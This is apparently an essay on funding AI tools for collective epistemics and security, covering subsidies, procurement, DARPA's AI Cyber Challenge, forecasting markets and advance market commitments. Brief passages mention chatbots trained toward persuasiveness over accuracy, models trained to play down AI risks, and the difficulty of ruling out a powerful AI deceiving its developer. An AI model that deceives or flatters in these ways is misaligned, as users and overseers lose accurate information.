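Both sides can therefore name somebody who wants the tool they expect the market to supply, but people often don't buy things that would benefit them. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) describes human forecasters, who assign probabilities to events and track how often they are right. Politicians and executives could use these methods, but few do. Forethought guesses that the methods don't help enough for an outsider to beat an experienced professional, and that professions change their habits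 slowly. It expects AI forecasts to spread more easily, partly because AI developers are already used to scoring their systems with numbers.

Forethought also points out that an AI trained to predict the stock market might develop excellent ideas about how the world works, but its developer would see only the predicted prices. A trader who is satisfied with the predictions has no reason to fund the research needed to extract those ideas.

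### When funding replaces private money

Suppose a donor gives $5 million to a start-up that makes AI negotiators. A venture fund that was about to invest the same amount puts its money into a food delivery app instead. The negotiators would have been built anyway, so the donation has in effect funded the delivery app and done almost nothing for existential security.

Forethought calls these problems "swamping and substitution effects", and they can also appear later. If the donor funds a start-up that no investor wanted, its product may take customers from other companies, which then invest less in similar tools. Progress would return to its old path unless the donor kept paying. Automation can also wipe out a head start, because work that costs $5 million now may cost very little in two years.

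These effects are weak in some cases. The market may take a year or two to adjust, which could be long enough for the tool to serve its purpose. Some work will also be slow to automate, such as biological experiments that require waiting for cells to grow. And a working prototype can attract private money by showing investors that a product is possible.

Donations are least likely to displace private investment in tools that the market rewards poorly, since there is little investment to displace. A donation to treaty verification is therefore less likely to replace private money than a donation to AI negotiators for retailers. Paying for a tool that would be built anyway is mostly a waste, but if no investor will fund it, the money probably adds something. A funder can learn which case it faces by asking whether investors have already turned the project down.

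Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*, studied whether government subsidies replace private research spending by comparing companies on either side of the cut-off for a large Czech programme. In small and medium-sized companies, each unit of subsidy was associated with about 2.3 units of extra spending on research and development. In large companies, the subsidies replaced private spending. Much of the difference seems to come from the smaller companies' difficulty raising money elsewhere. By the same logic, a grant to a large technology company for a deliberation tool is more likely to be wasted than one to a start-up that investors have ignored.

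But more spending did not clearly produce more inventions. Bajgar and Srholec found no increase in patents, and sales at the smaller companies rose only in the short term. The wider evidence also shows a smaller effect on spending than the Czech study did. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* combines 52 studies and finds that subsidies don't generally displace private investment, but don't attract much more of it either.

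These results could miss some displacement, because a subsidised company may grow while a rival gives up. Data on whole industries can capture this. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that when government funding for an industry's research rose by 10%, private funding rose by 5% to 6%. But its method relies on changes in defence research funding, and a defence company can hope that the government will buy what it invents. A grant for a tool that nobody plans to buy might attract less private money.

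### When a head start changes the outcome

Suppose AI models become good enough for a protective tool at month 0, and the danger it protects against arrives at month 12. The market would produce a usable version by month 18, and a grant would bring that forward to month 6. The tool would then be ready six months before the danger, instead of leaving the world exposed for six months.

Now suppose the market would deliver the tool at month 10. The grant still produces it at month 6, but the tool would have arrived before the danger even without the grant.

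| | Slow market | Faster market |
|---|---|---|
| Market delivers the tool | Month 18 | Month 10 |
| Grant delivers the tool | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Danger arrives | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Counterfactual acceleration | 12 months | 4 months |
| Exposure without the grant | 6 months | None |
| Exposure with the grant | None | None |

Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier a tool arrives because of an intervention. In the second case, where the market is faster, the grant still brings the tool forward by four months. That may have other benefits, but it no longer changes whether the tool or the danger comes first. The grant changes that order only if the danger arrives after the grant-funded tool would be ready but before the market would have built it. If a funder thinks the slow and faster markets are equally likely, the grant has only a 50% chance of changing the order.

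A grant could even make things worse. A company on course to deliver at month 10 might hear about the grant and abandon its own project. If the funded project then slips from month 6 to month 15, the grant leaves the world exposed for three months. Funding something every developer can use, such as a dataset, carries less of this risk. Forethought also expects good datasets to stay useful for longer than software written around one model.

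There is little systematic evidence on how long markets take to build these tools. In a podcast interview, Vaintrob estimates that AI models often have the necessary abilities at least months before anyone turns them into a usable tool, because there are more opportunities than people to pursue them. Vaintrob also recalls research from around late 2023 in which better prompting, extra training and similar changes improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing power used for their original training. So a specialised tool could be well ahead of the general models available at the time, though the lead may be quite different now.

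The example also assumes that people use the tool as soon as it exists. If a government needs eight months to approve software that the market delivers at month 10, officials start using it at month 18, and the six-month gap returns. If a grant gets the software finished by month 6, officials still can't use it until month 14, two months too late. Cutting the approval time to one month would let them use the market's version at month 11.

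### What stays expensive when AI does the building

As AI systems do more of the design, programming and testing, many tools will become much cheaper to build. This should make some of the neglected ones profitable. The hypothetical tool from earlier cost $50 million and brought its maker $22 million. Suppose $40 million of the cost was engineering, and AI cuts that by 90%. The tool would then cost $14 million, and a company could build it without a donor and make a profit of $8 million.

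The same saving would not make a treaty tool viable if the only two governments that could use it would pay no more than $10 million. Security audits, expert checks and winning over users still cost $10 million, which is now about 70% of the budget, up from a fifth. Cheap engineering therefore removes a lack of commercial demand as an obstacle for some tools, while for others the obstacle becomes the work that is still expensive.

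An AI company that can turn computing power into research has to choose what the research is for, and it can't sell a bank the computing time it spends on treaty verification. Vaintrob thinks these choices will increasingly determine how quickly different fields advance. Forethought can imagine leading AI projects steadily improving their models' forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results with other institutions, but it can as easily imagine them using AI almost entirely for technical research. If buyers pay much more for technical research, they will influence the choice just as they once influenced which start-ups could hire engineers.

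Developers also need a way to tell whether a tool is any good. Forethought thinks AI is so good at programming partly because developers can easily check whether code works. Forecasts are also fairly easy to score after the events. It is much harder to judge whether an AI has clarified a philosophical question or just written something satisfying. If developers train a system on answers that people like, it may become more persuasive instead of more accurate, possibly without anyone noticing. Buyers have the same difficulty, so even strong demand for good reasoning could reward the wrong product. Human experts can judge the answers, but as AI makes everything else cheaper, their time takes up a larger share of the budget.

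Trust could be the hardest thing to supply. Today, a good misinformation tracker needs editors and specialists, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of them. Once AI can do that work, anyone with enough computing power can build a tracker, including a government that wants to discredit its critics. Readers would then struggle to tell which of the many trackers to believe, so somebody they trust would have to check them.

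The first popular tool may also be hard to replace. Forethought describes a "trust lock-in" in which people adopt a tool because they trust it, others trust it because so many people use it, and the tool recommends itself over its rivals. Companies have a commercial reason to design tools that do this. A better tool that arrives a year late might then never catch up, even if it costs almost nothing to build. This makes the timing of early versions more important, although funders still have to judge which of them deserves to win.

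### General chatbots as free fact-checkers

People use chatbots to write emails, fix code and do their homework. The same chatbots will also check a rumour, often for free, so millions of people already have a rough collective-epistemics tool that no donor had to pay for.

Recent evidence on its quality is mixed but partly encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers (about 7%). The search engines failed in 18 of 120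 cases (15%), meaning that the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links.

Mike Caulfield, a researcher on digital literacy, told NPR that if three-quarters of students did this well with a search engine, "you would be ecstatic".

Other tests set a higher standard and found more problems. Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This result is compatible with NPR's, because a chatbot can reject a false story and still get a date wrong. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its donor-funded benchmark, describes a test that asked leading models the same questions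 every day for ten weeks. The models answered many of the 22 analysed questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the sensitive political questions. But they sometimes presented old figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

Commercial pressure doesn't always make chatbots' answers more accurate. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they did answer, the error rate rose from about 26% to 35%. Users presumably prefer an answer to a refusal, so companies competing for users have a reason to make their chatbots answer.

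One reader of Forethought's article expects the market to correct this as more businesses adopt AI, because businesses need systems that are right rather than pleasant. That seems likely for mistakes a business will notice, such as a wrong figure in an invoice. It is less likely for questions where the truth is inconvenient for the developer. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp*, a 2026 forum post, raises the concern that AI companies will train their models not to voice concerns about AI development. A customer who asked whether AI was dangerous might never find out that the answer was too reassuring.

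The developer's country can matter too. NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims that favored China, and the chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026).

Chatbots may also depend on the work they seem to replace. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others on false stories that had received little credible coverage. AI models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the others. Some of this difference may arise because fact-checkers choose stories that are easier to disprove. Published corrections also don't always help. Full Fact (2026) found that several models were still giving out misinformation about claims after it had written about them. But if fact-checks improve chatbots' answers, AI companies benefit from work they don't have to pay for,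 and chatbots could get worse as charities like Full Fact lose money and publish less.

Even an accurate chatbot would replace only some of the missing tools. It answers one person at a time, so it doesn't build a public record of a politician's dishonesty, as reliability tracking would. It can explain a treaty to two governments, but it can't inspect a data centre or prove to both sides that it is keeping their secrets.

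Free chatbots also make specialised tools harder to sell. A start-up might build a fact-checker that makes half as many mistakes as a chatbot, but few people will pay $10 a month for it if their free chatbot seems good enough, especially as they rarely find out which of its answers were wrong.

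## Can governments create the missing demand by buying?

A government can buy a fact-checker for everybody and fund it with taxes, so nobody can get out of paying by waiting for others to contribute. Public procurement, the purchase of goods, services or research by government bodies, is therefore an obvious remedy when tools lack commercial demand.

Governments can create demand in several ways. A health ministry that subscribes to an outbreak-forecasting service is buying a finished product. A defence ministry that pays a laboratory to find out whether satellites can spot a hidden data centre is buying research, and it may not want the resulting product. A government can also require others to buy a product, as fire regulations do with smoke alarms in hotels.

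Ordinary government purchases mainly help tools that already exist. Research contracts can start work much earlier, but the developer needs another customer when the contract ends. A legal requirement to use a tool costs the government little and can create thousands of customers at once, but many of them will look for the cheapest product that passes inspection.

### Making companies buy assurance

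In May 2026, CNAS recommended that governments use their role as customers to send "strong demand signals for safe and secure AI". It expects rigid rules to work badly because the technology changes fast, and prefers measures that make companies bear the costs of unsafe products. Its other proposals include clearer legal liability, support for AI insurance, and compulsory disclosure to the government of some serious risks.

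A department could, for example, refuse to buy any AI system that independent testers had not examined for dangerous behavior. Its influence would depend on how much the developer valued the department's business. If the government brings in 2% of a developer's profit and meeting its conditions would cost 3% of that profit, the developer would be better off losing the contract.

A law applies even to companies that sell nothing to the government. In *Assuring growth*, a paper for the British think tank Social Market Foundation, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) argue that binding standards would create demand for AI assurance, much as emissions standards led companies to invest in climate technology. They add that merely requiring companies to report emissions would not have led to that investment. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose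 models to evaluate the models, reduce their risks, protect them from attackers and document serious incidents. Each of these duties gives assurance suppliers potential customers.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted Britain to spend three years turning its detailed but voluntary guidance into binding standards for significant risks. Britain would coordinate these standards with the EU and the United States, which would help suppliers sell the same product in all three markets. Meanwhile, the government would raise the standards for its own purchases and give £10 million in seed grants. They also proposed £50 million for prizes and other payments that depend on results.

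Fourteen months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out a gentler plan that would not oblige companies to buy anything. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics for people who assess AI systems, describe the skills they need, and work out what information their clients should give them. The government also announced £11 million for new ways to assess highly capable AI, slightly more than the proposed seed grants.

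The government considered certifying methods of assurance and accrediting the firms that use them, but judged the market too immature. Experts are still working out how to assess AI systems, so a certificate might suggest that they agree when they do not. The roadmap cites research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

This is a serious objection to compulsory audits, because a law that requires them before anyone can do them well will create a market for bad ones. But weak demand is one reason good methods are slow to appear, so postponing the law also delays the methods. Binding standards seem most promising where inspectors can already tell whether a product works. For instance, they could send a DNA synthesis company a test order containing a dangerous sequence and see whether its software flags it. No such test would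 rule out that a powerful AI system is deceiving its developer.

Standards also do little to create demand for public fact-checkers or neutral mediators. A government can require a laboratory to test its products, but it can hardly make citizens subscribe to a fact-checker or foreign states accept a mediator. It would have to spend its own money on these tools.

### Paying for research without becoming a customer

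The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), awards grants rather than making purchases. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund's first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The fund had £27 million for 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. Governments, charities and companies contributed, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

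One group of economists is studying how rules and incentives could help keep AI systems under control. Another team hopes to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict. A grant suits such work because nobody could yet write a useful specification for the finished product. But a grant doesn't oblige the institute to use the results. If the economists develop a good theory, somebody else will have to turn it into software and find a customer.

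Grants are also easy to discontinue. The announcement said applications for the next round would open in the summer. A later page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, states that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. An agency that used a tool every day would notice if the contract for it was about to end, but a funder doesn't lose a working service when a research grant runs out.

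### How precisely should a government ask?

Officials who buy research have to decide how precisely to specify what they want. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares two approaches within a US Air Force programme for small businesses. In conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018, it also held open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

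Winning companies might have done well without an award, so the study compared companies that scored just above the cut-off with companies that scored just below it. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined the cut-off. Winning was largely a matter of luck for companies close to the cut-off. The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won such an award.

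| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture funding | Up 12 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Patent | Up 8.9 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Further awards from small-business research programmes | No clear effect | More likely |

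The open awards did better even though they were smaller, at about $50,000 compared with $150,000 for conventional awards. The conventional awards seemed mainly to help companies win more of them, but the evidence for this was weaker.

Openness itself seems to help, even allowing for the fact that open competitions attracted younger companies, more of them from places like Silicon Valley. Open awards led to more military contracts and more original patents among 507 companies that had previously entered conventional competitions. Within the conventional programme, vaguer topics produced more patents than precise ones. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the margins of error are wide and a company's later contract may be for a different technology. One of the researchers also works for the Air Force.

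A $50,000 award can help a start-up show investors that a very large customer is interested. Anduril, which makes military software and hardware, got its first US government contract through an open competition in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts.

The Air Force encouraged companies to adapt products they were already developing for private customers. In a broader sample, an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by 9.4 percentage points, and by 16.4 points among companies outside aerospace and defence. Open competitions therefore seem to work partly by adding public demand to private demand, so they are much less helpful for a tool with no private customers. An open call for existential-security tools would probably attract many proposals for attack-detection software and few for treaty verification.

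The US Department of Energy's grants suggest a compromise. The department asks for work on a broad subject, such as underground energy, without specifying a device, and earlier research by Howell found that these grants had strong positive effects. A government could ask for ways to check compliance with a limit on AI training without exposing either side's secrets, and let applicants choose the method. But few foreign ministries could match the Air Force, whose small awards can lead to enormous contracts.

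### The AI Cyber Challenge

Open-source code has many users but no natural buyer for its security. In 2023 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build AI systems that could find and repair flaws in such code without human help. The prize money was $30.5 million, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*. AI companies donated access to their models, and the seven finalists agreed to release their systems as free software. Because anyone could use the results, the government was buying a public good.

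The technical results were good. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. The average cost was about $152 per task.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, a later academic analysis counted 25, and Woeste reports that engineers reproduced 27. Some of the 27 were not security problems by the affected projects' standards.

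That analysis, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, also shows that the competition rewarded reliability as much as new ideas. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. In their test, an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software varied inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists' systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, mostly because language models could understand the code. But the systems missed some of the easier flaws, for example because a large project filled their disks. A system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

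Repairs were harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI programs the flaws to fix, then had people inspect the repairs that passed every automatic test. Between 38% and 46% of these were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the software did. A buyer that accepted repairs because they passed automatic tests would have paid for many bad ones.

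A system can also win a competition without being a usable product. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credits for about six days of work, far more than most volunteers who maintain open-source code could afford. *OSS-CRS* (2026) examined all seven systems and found that they depended too heavily on the competition's infrastructure for ordinary use. The paper's software removes some of these obstacles. An adapted version of the winning system then found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight real projects.

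DARPA and a federal health research agency had added $1.4 million to encourage real use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time this scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. The teams earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. The work continued afterwards. Woeste reports that one finalist's system has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and the maintainers have already fixed 36 of them.

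Power companies, hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to use the systems. Theori, which finished third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some operators did not understand how the technology would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits, which finished second, had more success looking for flaws in medical devices with the US health department, which had an interest in the result and helped bring the developers and users together.

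The market might have produced similar tools soon anyway. In April 2026, eight months after the final, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found many serious software flaws. Trail of Bits, which makes a cheaper alternative, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 or more using Claude for this work without realising it. DARPA may therefore have advanced what AI could do by only months, but it also made free tools available to people who could not pay commercial prices.

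### Forecasts that no agency adopted

US intelligence agencies have paid for better forecasts several times, with less success. DARPA closed an early experiment, the Policy Analysis Market, in 2003 after critics in Congress accused it of letting people profit from predicting terrorism (Atlas Institute, 2026).

In 2010, the intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where participants traded points instead of money. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, and a later study found the market more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. The comparison was difficult because five outside analysts had to infer probabilities from the reports, and Mandel disputed the study's conclusion in *Too soon to tell* (2019).

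Between 2010 and 2015, the agencies' research arm, IARPA, also ran a forecasting competition. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, trained its forecasters, put them in teams, and gave more weight to forecasts from those with the best records. Its forecasts were more accurate than the classified market's.

Almost none of this reached the reports that officials read. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives an estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for senior officials, took over the market but later handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's role was to develop new methods, and its leaders decided that running a mature system was someone else's job. Funding for the market ended in 2020.

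Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the obstacles. Their answers fell into five groups, and one person could give several.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as analysts' lack of professional incentives | 60% |
| Little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy | 48% |
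| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

The interviewees all knew the programmes and many had connections to them, so they may not represent the agencies as a whole. But their answers suggest that a cheaper or simpler forecasting tool would not have solved the main problems. An AI system could replace thousands of volunteer forecasters, but an analyst who has spent 20 years building a reputation for expertise might resent it as much as they would resent the volunteers.

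A public forecasting platform stayed open for a while after the classified market closed. It began at Georgetown University as Foretell, moved to the University of Maryland as INFER, and then joined the research organisation RAND. RAND notes that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave INFER seed funding and that the programme hoped to expand to classified government sites. In May 2025, RAND (2025) still wanted it to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions. It has since closed, and RAND's archive of its results records 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts.

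The research left a proven training method and a group of forecasters with public track records, and the Good Judgment Project's leaders later founded a company that sells forecasts. Britain created a government programme, Cosmic Bazaar, which INFER (2023) describes as an attempt to make intelligence analysis more rigorous. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would have American agencies try again by combining their forecasts, partly to reveal where they disagree. But a new platform would have the same problem as the old one unless some office had both a budget to run it and a duty to consult it.

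### What elections did to city platforms

Madrid and Barcelona went further than the intelligence agencies, because each city built a deliberation tool and used it. Both platforms did work that AI deliberation tools are meant to improve, such as collecting thousands of residents' proposals and finding the ones with wide support, though neither began as an AI product.

Madrid launched its platform in 2015 under a new left-wing mayor, Manuela Carmena. It ran on Consul, free software that the city developed. Residents could propose policies and vote on how to spend part of the budget, which soon reached €100 million a year. Proposals needed support from 1% of residents aged 16 or over to reach a citywide vote, and only two did in the first years. The city later created a panel of randomly chosen residents to examine popular proposals.

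A conservative-led coalition that took office in 2019 kept the website but replaced the panel's randomly chosen residents with politicians and officials. It later resumed participatory budgeting on a smaller scale. Some of Consul's developers continued their work through a foundation in the Netherlands, and cities in many other countries still use the software.

Barcelona started with a version of Consul in 2016 and then wrote its own free software, Decidim. Tens of thousands of people helped draft the city's four-year plan. An association of users and developers now helps govern the software, and the European Union used it for a continent-wide consultation in 2021 and 2022. Barcelona kept the platform after its mayor, Ada Colau, lost office in 2023. This was an easier test than Madrid's, because the new mayor's party had governed alongside Colau's.

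In both cities, public money paid for software that outlasted the government that bought it. Other cities could adopt the code without asking Madrid or Barcelona, and their use of it gave developers a reason to maintain it. The promise to act on residents' decisions was less durable. A new mayor can leave a deliberation tool running and ignore its results, so a funder who wants the tool to influence decisions also has to consider the law or budget that gives those results some force.

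### Slow purchases, cancelled grants and distrust

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed their grants in July 2024, and Britain's innovation fund was due to open for applications in spring 2026. Several generations of AI models can appear in that time. Governments could avoid some of this delay. The Air Force asked for a first result within three months in its open competitions, compared with nine in its conventional programme.

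A government can also cancel what its predecessor bought. In April 2025, the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants for research on misinformation. It said it would not support work against misinformation if that work could be used to restrict protected speech. The foundation had earlier paid for several prototypes to help journalists and others find and correct false claims, and their developers had few commercial customers to turn to.

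Full Fact says it lost its funding from American technology companies because of the same administration. If it is right, public and corporate funding for truth tools can disappear together, so relying on both protects a developer less than it seems to. Attack-detection software is safer from such reversals because no political party wants hospitals hit by ransomware.

Public money can also make people distrust the tool. In April 2022, the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board, which it said would coordinate the department's own work. Critics called it a "Ministry of Truth". The department suspended the board within weeks and abolished it in August. A fact-checker with a government contract would face similar suspicion. The opposition would suspect a favor if the fact-checker confirmed a minister's figures, and the minister would have a reason not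 to renew the contract if it contradicted them.

A government can reduce this problem by buying things that people of any party can inspect and reuse, such as an open dataset of official statistics or a public test of chatbots' accuracy. It can also pay through an independent body with a budget fixed for several years, although parliament could still change the law. Forecasts for officials' own use avoid most of the problem because the public doesn't have to trust those forecasts.

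Buying tools for treaty verification is harder, since neither state would trust a tool that its rival had bought. The two states could instead pay for one together and give their own experts access to the code. They would have to agree on the price and on what the tool must do before it was built.

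## Can a promise to buy bring a missing tool into existence?

An advance market commitment sets the price and the specification before anyone builds the product. This protects a company whose only possible customers, such as two governments negotiating a treaty, could otherwise push the price below cost once the tool was finished. If the governments have signed a contract to pay $60 million for a tool that passes an agreed test, the company can show that contract to investors before it hires anyone.

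A funder that promises to buy a tool pays only if the tool works, but the funder has to describe it in advance well enough for a stranger to tell a good one from a bad one. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed such promises in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect people too poor to be attractive customers.

### The terms of the promise

The first large trial of a promise to buy was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for these vaccines. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt) describes the terms.

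Funders start by writing a specification. An existing vaccine already covered the strains common in rich countries, so the donors wanted vaccines that also covered strains common in poorer ones. Funders also need a judge who gains nothing from the verdict. If they judged the product themselves, they could save money by failing it, and developers would stay away.

The next term is the price, which was $7 for each of a manufacturer's early doses. Half was a top-up from the donors' $1.5 billion, and the rest came from the countries using the vaccine and from GAVI, a partnership that helps poorer countries buy vaccines. Once a manufacturer had used up its share of the top-ups, it could charge no more than $3.50 a dose. The higher early price helped it recover its spending on research and factories, and the cap protected countries that had come to depend on the vaccine.

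In return, manufacturers had to supply a fixed number of doses every year for ten years. The drug company GSK promised 30 million a year, which was 15% of the 200 million GAVI wanted, so it could collect 15% of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that money would run out after about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply.

In a model by Snyder and colleagues, a single manufacturer supplies all 200 million doses a year when payment is linked to supply. Without that link, it supplies only 55 million, because it can build a smaller factory and still collect the whole $1.5 billion, but more slowly. The net benefit to society falls from $9.1 billion to $1.7 billion. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a software developer would need a different duty, such as fixing flaws and keeping the tool working with new AI models for as long as the contract lasts.

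A commitment also needs an end date, since funders can't set money aside forever. The vaccine contracts lasted ten years, after which the price cap would no longer apply.

The donors' advance market commitment guaranteed GSK a price for its early doses, but it did not guarantee that most of them would be sold. Manufacturers had to supply the doses if countries wanted them, but GAVI did not have to order them. To reduce the risk of unsold doses, the UN children's agency UNICEF agreed to buy at least 20% of GSK's promised supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third.

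### How large the promise must be

A developer has a financial reason to start work if it expects to earn at least as much as it spends. Let *C* be the cost of development and *p* the probability that the product passes the test. If it passes, the developer receives the promised payment *A* and also earns *R* from other customers. The condition is then

*p* × (*A* + *R*) ≥ *C*.

Suppose a tool costs $20 million to develop, has a 40% chance of passing, and would earn $15 million from other customers if it passes. Without a commitment, the developer expects to earn only $6 million (0.4 × 15), so it doesn't start. To break even on average, the developer must earn $50 million if the tool passes (20 / 0.4). Other customers would provide $15 million of that, so the commitment must be at least $35 million.

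The funder pays nothing 60% of the time, so its expected bill is $14 million. If it gave the developer a $10 million grant at the start, a commitment of $10 million would be enough, and the expected bill would still be $14 million, so paying only for success doesn't save money in this example. But it does discourage developers who know their chances are poor. A developer with a 10% chance of success would accept a $20 million grant, but it would not spend $20 million of its own on a 10% chance of earning $50 million.

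The commitment has to be larger if several developers compete. Suppose two developers each have an independent 40% chance of success, and they split the payment equally if both succeed. A successful developer then has a 60% chance of receiving the whole payment and a 40% chance of receiving half, so on average it gets 80%. The commitment must therefore be $43.75 million for a successful developer to receive an average of $35 million. The table assumes that every successful developer still earns $15 million from other customers.

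| Number of developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Commitment needed | Funder's expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $35 million | $14 million |
| 2 | 64% | About $44 million | $28 million |
| 3 | 78% | About $54 million | $42 million |

Each extra developer adds $14 million to the expected bill, but the third raises the chance of success by only about 14 percentage points, compared with 40 for the first. The third might still be worth paying for if the tool could prevent a catastrophe. If the developers take customers from one another, the commitment has to be even larger.

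Waiting also makes the promise more expensive. If the developer spends all $20 million at the start, receives its revenue five years later, and has investors who want a return of 15% a year, the commitment must be about $86 million. Developers can finish many AI tools much faster than a vaccine, so waiting adds less to the commitment for those tools.

A commitment wastes money if the developer would build the tool without it. This would happen if other customers would pay $60 million for the tool, because the developer would then expect $24 million from them. It would also happen if AI cut the cost of development from $20 million to $2 million, because the $6 million expected from other customers would then be enough. A funder could limit the waste and reward speed by reducing the payment for every month the tool takes to arrive.

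### What the vaccine money achieved

GSK and Pfizer signed the first supply contracts in 2010, and a vaccine from the Serum Institute of India qualified in 2019. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that the three vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, each additional year of healthy life cost only $83.

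These figures show that the vaccines worked, but the commitment's contribution is less clear. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. The Serum Institute developed its vaccine later but also received substantial push funding. The commitment therefore probably did little to start new research.

The donors' promise to buy may have done more to increase production. Soon after European regulators approved its vaccine in March 2009, GSK opened a $411 million factory in Singapore that could make 300 million doses a year. The factory could also supply other markets, so the donors' money was not the only reason to build it.

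Kremer and colleagues compared the rollout of the pneumococcal vaccine with that of a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. GAVI helped countries buy the rotavirus vaccine over a similar period, but without an advance commitment. In the countries GAVI supports, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million additional years of healthy life would have been lost.

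The comparison is suggestive, but it relies on only one other vaccine, rotavirus, which governments might have been slower to adopt for reasons unrelated to the funding. Kremer and colleagues helped design the commitment, so they have a stake in how it is judged, though they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

They argue that the vaccine saves lives so cheaply that the commitment was worthwhile even if there was only a small chance it sped up adoption. That depends on how small the chance was. Donors had committed about $1.24 billion of the fund by early 2020. If the commitment was responsible for a tenth of the 700,000 lives saved, the top-ups cost about $18,000 per life, on top of the ordinary price of the vaccines. If it was responsible for a hundredth, they cost about $180,000 per life, and the donors could probably have done more good with another health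 programme.

Some activists objected that $3.50 a dose was more than the vaccines cost to make. GSK and Pfizer later kept supplying them at $2.90, so at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less from the start. But the donors could not know this in advance, and they had much more to lose by offering too little than too much. In one calculation by Kremer and colleagues, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if there was only a 4% chance that the companies would refuse the lower price. By the same reasoning, generous payments make sense for a tool that might prevent a catastrophe, provided it would really help.

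### Why a nearly finished product is easier

When a vaccine is in late trials, funders can tell from the results roughly what they will get. They mainly need to persuade companies to build enough factories. For a malaria vaccine in 2004, funders would have had to describe a product that nobody had made. They might have set a standard that no company could reach, or one that a company could meet with a vaccine nobody wanted.

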